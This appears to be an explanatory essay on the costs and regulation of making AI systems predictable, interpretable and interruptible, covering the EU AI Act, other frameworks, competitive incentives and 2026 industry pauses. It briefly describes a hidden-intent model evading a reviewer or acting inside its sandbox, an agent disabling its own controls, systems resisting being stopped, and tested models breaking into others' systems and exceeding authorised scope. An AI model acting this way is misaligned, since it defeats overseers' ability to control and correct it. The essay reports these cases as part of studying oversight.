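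A shop's coding agent with access to live systems can work freely in a copy of the site, where mistakes only waste time. A classifier checks changes to the live site, and the old version is ready to restore. A person reviews any request to delete records, change permissions or send data outside, along with a short plan. If 20 of every 10,000 actions need this review and each takes three minutes, the reviews take an hour. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite finding that most testers approved a dangerous command. Those testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is a good reason to send the reviewer very few requests.

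The shop might first set a limit on irreversible harm, then choose the design that sacrifices the least within that limit. It can learn from a hundred two-minute outages but might not survive one irreversible leak, even if a leak and an outage have the same expected loss.

A medical triage assistant reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and tells them to go to hospital, see a doctor or rest at home. Its most harmful mistake would be telling someone having a heart attack to rest. Stopping the system afterwards wouldn't undo the delay in that patient's treatment, so the clinic depends on predicting where the assistant will be wrong. Variety has no value here, and a fixed form has little downside as long as it leaves room for unusual symptoms.

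Suppose 10,000 patients include 100 emergencies, and the clinic's existing telephone line, staffed by nurses, misses five in every 100:

| Design | Emergencies missed | Needless hospital visits |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed threshold | 8 | 600 |
| Cautious threshold | 3 | 1,500 |
| Cautious threshold, and a nurse calls back | 4 | 500 |

Having a nurse call back everyone the assistant flags takes about 133 hours at five minutes per call. That costs $8,000 at $60 an hour, while 100 fewer visits at $500 each save $50,000, so the third design costs less and misses fewer emergencies than the relaxed threshold. The choice between the two remaining designs depends on how much the clinic values avoiding the one emergency that the nurse wrongly sends home. The clinic could decide by requiring no more missed emergencies than on the telephone line, then choosing the cheapest design that qualifies, which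 is the one with the nurse. Listing the symptoms behind each recommendation would shorten her calls. Patients with obvious emergencies should go straight to hospital without waiting for a call.

The clinic should apply the same limit to each age group and language. An assistant that misses an average of four emergencies in 100 could be missing one in 100 among English speakers and ten in 100 among everyone else. Testing this takes far more than 100 emergencies, because in a sample that small, the difference between four misses and five could easily be chance.

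### Where expected harm is a poor guide

Nobody knows the probability of a rare catastrophe well enough to calculate the expected harm. If the shop tests its agent 10,000 times without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At 200,000 actions a year, the test is consistent with anything from no disasters to about 60 a year. Shah and colleagues argue that developers must prepare for harms severe enough to affect humanity before there is clear evidence, because they can't wait to see the harm happen.

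A certain loss of $1 million also has the same expected value as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion. A large insurer might be indifferent between them, but the shop could pay $1 million and would be ruined by a $1 billion loss. For losses that nobody could recover from, a fixed limit on risk is a better rule than choosing the lowest total. A limit of zero would rule out every agent, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and justify the figure.

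Probabilities measured in ordinary use don't apply to an opponent. A sorter that misses 5 per cent of dangerous actions in testing may miss nearly all of them once an attacker learns which kind it misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look benign or do its damage inside the sandbox. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose a different calculation for misuse by people. Testers first try to evade the safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes. The developer then uses that estimate to model how many would-be attackers the effort would deter, and keeps updating the result after release.

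The result also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose each of the agent's harmful actions costs the shop $50,000 and its customers another $300,000. If the developer counts both, the slow stage of the classifier is worth adding only when a false alarm costs at least about $45, compared with $6.40 when only the shop's losses count. Including customers' losses in the calculation doesn't oblige the shop to pay for them.

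## What do law and competition leave to the developer?

A company that ignores the losses its systems cause other people will choose weaker safeguards than one that counts them, unless the law requires otherwise. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on accuracy, transparency and human oversight, which roughly match predictability, interpretability and interruptibility. But it contains no figure for how accurate a system must be, how much of its reasoning people must be able to follow, or how quickly it must stop. Developers set those levels themselves, while competing with companies that may choose lower ones.

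### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes two groups:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the EU laws listed in Annex I | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

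A tool for writing fiction or booking business travel would normally fall outside both groups.

The general starting date was originally 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to its preamble, keeping the old date would have risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". The new dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the standards are late again. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note of 3 December, gives the same dates.

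Systems already on the market get more lenient treatment. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This exemption could discourage improvements, because a company that rebuilds an old tool to make it easier to stop might change the design significantly and then have to meet all the other duties.

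The Omnibus also moved machinery, which may include some warehouse robots, out of the main high-risk rules. The European Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can lift particular duties where existing safety law protects people equally well.

### What the Act requires for each property

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and emails rejections to those at the bottom. Under the Act, the seller is the provider and the employer who uses the software is the deployer.

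On predictability, the European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires a system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently on both throughout its life. This probably doesn't mean that the same CV must always get the same score. A tool whose scores vary slightly could still be equally accurate every month, so the seller may not need slower, repeatable computation. If the tool keeps learning after its release, the seller must also limit feedback loops, such as the tool learning to prefer graduates of one university because it has already recommended many of them.

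Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the seller's instructions must tell the employer how accurate the tool was in testing and any known circumstances that could change that accuracy. This resembles the validity envelope described earlier. If the tool works well on English CVs and badly on translated ones, the employer should learn this before using it. The instructions must also state what computing resources the tool needs, so the employer can see some of the computing needed for inference.

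Article 13 requires the tool to be transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable". A seller can therefore use a large neural network that nobody fully understands, provided the employer can tell what a score means and when to distrust it. The article doesn't require access to activations or a readable chain of thought.

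The duty on interruptibility is more specific. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system can ignore, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The seller can build these measures into the tool or identify measures for the employer to put in place.

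The article gives no time limit for the stop and doesn't define a safe state. Suppose the recruitment tool is sending 20 rejections a minute when a recruiter notices that it penalises career breaks. If it takes ten minutes to stop, it rejects another 200 people. A safe state might mean holding all unsent emails and passing the remaining CVs to staff. The recruiter must be able to put rejected applicants back on the list, but the article doesn't deal with consequences outside the system, such as an applicant accepting a worse job in the meantime.

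Article 14 also doesn't mention systems that resist being stopped. It does require that people can "effectively" oversee a system, so a regulator could argue that such a system doesn't comply. The security duties in Article 15 are about unauthorised outsiders, so they don't clearly cover an agent that disables its own controls.

Article 14 sets a numerical requirement only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each check took two minutes, 500 matches a day would take about 33 hours of staff time, twice as much as with one checker. The rule has an exception for policing, migration and border control, where the law may treat a second check as disproportionate.

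For everything else, the people overseeing the system must be able to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. But the law doesn't limit how many decisions one person may review in an hour. An employer could give a recruiter 400 rankings to approve in a morning. This would probably produce the approval fatigue described earlier, and the employer would have to argue that the oversight was still effective.

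### Where the law lets developers weigh costs

Phrases such as "appropriate" and "as appropriate and proportionate" let developers weigh a safeguard against the risk it reduces. Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A tool that only sorts CVs for a recruiter to read therefore needs less oversight than one that rejects people by itself.

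The European Commission's text of *Article 9*, on risk management, covers only risks that design, development or better information can reasonably reduce. The seller must reduce those risks "in as far as technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The seller must also consider how its safeguards affect one another and strike "an appropriate balance" between them. An earlier version of the law would have required developers to reduce risks as far as possible.

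None of these phrases mentions money. A seller could argue that a second reviewer for every application is out of proportion to the risk, but its case would be weaker if it admitted that a safeguard was feasible and proportionate and that it left the safeguard out only to save money. The hardest phrase to limit is in Article 15, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Read literally, this could require a backup for every component, but it probably requires much less when read together with Article 9. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

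Article 9 requires the seller to test its tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but leaves the seller to choose them. A seller might decide, before testing, that the tool must agree with a panel of recruiters on at least 95 per cent of CVs in every age group.

A newer rule shows how lawmakers can protect people while leaving room for creative work. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm William Fry, the provider of a general image generator breaks the rule if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ability to make them isn't enough on its own. The firm adds that a provider would struggle to meet the safeguards standard with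 terms of use alone.

The Omnibus lists refusal training, output filters and cleaned training data among the possible safeguards. For adults, the ban doesn't cover cartoons and non-realistic artistic nudes that don't realistically depict identifiable people. A precise filter could therefore allow an illustrator's lawful work. A provider that chooses a filter blocking all nudity gives up more creative range than the law requires.

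### China and Singapore

China and Singapore have published non-binding guidance on the same properties. China's is the *AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0*, from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Singapore's is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority.

| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | TC260 framework | Singapore's agent framework |
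|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding?** | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 | No | No |
| **Predictability** | Appropriate accuracy, stated in the instructions | Continual improvement | Checks after release that the agent still works as expected |
| **Interpretability** | Output that the deployer can interpret | Continual improvement, including in internal structure and reasoning | An identity for each agent, so that people can trace its behaviour |
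| **Interruptibility** | A stop that leaves the system in a safe state | Circuit breakers and one-click control for highly autonomous systems | Kill switches that the agent can't tamper with |

The kill switches come from a case study in which the Singaporean authority applied its framework to an open-source agent, OpenClaw. The voluntary guidance is more precise here than the binding law, since Article 14 doesn't require a stop mechanism to be out of the system's reach. TC260's wording on internal structure also goes beyond Article 13. Neither framework is legally binding, though a customer might write the same terms into a contract.

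### What compliance costs

The available estimate of compliance costs under the European rules is second-hand. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), an article on a trade news site, attributes to the European Commission a figure of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The figure covers all of a system's added compliance costs and doesn't separate those for transparency, oversight or accuracy.

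A cost per system weighs most on small sellers. To cover €40,400, a seller whose tool handles 10,000 job openings would need about €4 per opening, while a seller with 200 openings would need €202. The Omnibus extends some of the relief for small companies, including lower maximum fines, to somewhat larger ones, but this doesn't remove the difference in cost per opening.

Oversight costs, by contrast, grow with use. Suppose an employer gets 100,000 applications a year, and recruiters paid €30 an hour spend two minutes checking each ranking. The checking takes about 3,300 hours and costs €100,000 a year, more than twice the upper estimate for the whole system. If the recruiters check only the rejections near the cut-off, the cost might fall to €10,000. The Act doesn't specify how much checking is required, so the employer's choice could affect the total cost more than the paperwork does.

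Vague wording also makes compliance harder. The European Union acknowledges in the Omnibus that late standards and late preparation by national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Without a standard, each company has to work out what "appropriate" means, and a cautious one may build more than it needs. A precise rule, such as "the system must stop within five seconds", would be easier to interpret but would suit some products badly. Five seconds is too long for an industrial saw and needlessly short for software that ranks CVs overnight.

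### Why paying alone may be a losing strategy

Suppose two companies sell equally good recruitment tools for €100 per job opening (all figures here are invented). Running the tool costs them €80 per opening, and safeguards would add €10. Employers have 10,000 openings a year and mostly buy the cheaper tool. A company that adds safeguards raises its price to €110 to cover them.

| | Second company has no safeguards | Second company has safeguards |
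|---|---|---|
| **First company has no safeguards** | €100,000 each | First €180,000, second €20,000 |
| **First company has safeguards** | First €20,000, second €180,000 | €100,000 each |

Each company earns more without safeguards, whatever the other does, so neither adds them. If both added them, they would earn just as much as if neither did, and applicants would be safer. A company that added safeguards could absorb the cost and keep its price at €100, but it would make half the profit per sale.

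The loss could last longer for a developer of the most capable models. If it stops training for a month to fix a fault, its rivals may by then have better models and more money to spend on the next ones. The company least willing to stop would then lead the industry.

Reliability is worth money to buyers, although this argument assumes that they don't care about the safeguards. If a clear explanation of each ranking saves a recruiter 20 minutes per opening, at €30 an hour, it is worth the extra €10 even to an employer with no interest in safety. Mills adds that employers can't pass all of their legal risk under the AI Act to their suppliers, which gives them another reason to buy the safer tool. But buyers pay for what protects them, and the applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects aren't its customers. Most of those applicants never find out why they were rejected.

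Liability can make the seller pay for that harm. Suppose one opening in 25 leads to a wrongful rejection that costs the applicant €500, an average of €20 per opening, and safeguards prevent three quarters of this harm. If the seller compensates every victim, the safer tool costs its seller €15 per opening, €10 for safeguards and €5 in claims, while the other tool costs €20 in claims. The safer tool is then €5 cheaper to sell. But if only one victim in three gets compensation, the safer tool costs €11.67 and the other €6.67, so the safer tool is €5 more expensive. With these figures, safeguards save the seller money only if more than two thirds of victims get compensation.

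A tool that records why it rejected each applicant gives the applicants it wronged the evidence they need, so a seller that expects to lose in court may prefer a tool nobody can interpret. Duties to keep records and explain outputs are therefore more useful when they apply to every seller.

Insurance can turn rare and uncertain claims into a regular price, but only if insurers can tell safer products from riskier ones. If they can't and charge both sellers in the example an average premium of €12.50, the company with safeguards pays €22.50 in total and the other pays €12.50. Insurers may learn to tell the products apart by studying past claims, but new kinds of AI system have few. Neither liability nor insurance does much about a disaster that costs more than the company's assets and insurance coverage combined.

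Shared rules solve the problem in the table by ruling out the choice to sell without safeguards. Both sellers then charge €110 and earn €100,000. This works only if the rules cover all the important competitors and somebody enforces them. But under the AI Act, a rival that released its tool before December 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without the new safeguards, and sellers competing outside Europe may face no such duties. The Act's high-risk duties also apply to finished systems for particular uses, and don't specify when a developer should stop training its next model.

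### What companies gave up in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's own rules for developing more capable models, took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The competitive argument predicts this, since a company loses less by pausing when it is well ahead.

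Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some work that summer, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic may have lost some safety information as well as time by halting the evaluations, because such tests are one way to find out what a model can do.

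In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

Neither company appears to have published how much computing capacity stood idle, how much revenue it lost, or whether its rivals gained on it, so the pauses can't be used to calculate an alignment tax. Two weeks without one kind of training could lose a company a lot if it delayed a model by two weeks, or almost nothing if the engineers used the same chips for something else. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the August pause didn't prevent that launch.

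These decisions count against the strongest version of the competitive argument, that no company would ever stop alone. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop when it matters most, because the summer pauses were short and followed incidents, and OpenAI might have lost customers anyway by offering an unreliable product. A harder test would be a long delay over a harm that falls mostly on outsiders, while a competitor is about to release a better model.

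AI company leaders disagree about whether companies need to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed managing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay shows that a company can hold back a model it has doubts about without an agreement, but not that every company would. Anthropic's change of policy suggests that even a company that worries about the risks may not want to commit to pausing while others continue.

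Pausing training does not make a company's released products interruptible. When OpenAI stopped its training runs in August, an employer already using one of its released models to screen applicants got no new way to stop the software or withdraw a rejection. The developer decides when a pause starts and ends, whereas a stop button has to work for the employer, on a system that is already running. A pause and a stop button can even substitute for each other. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it couldn't rely on the model to stay within its limits, and a model that people could reliably confine and stop might have been safe enough to release.
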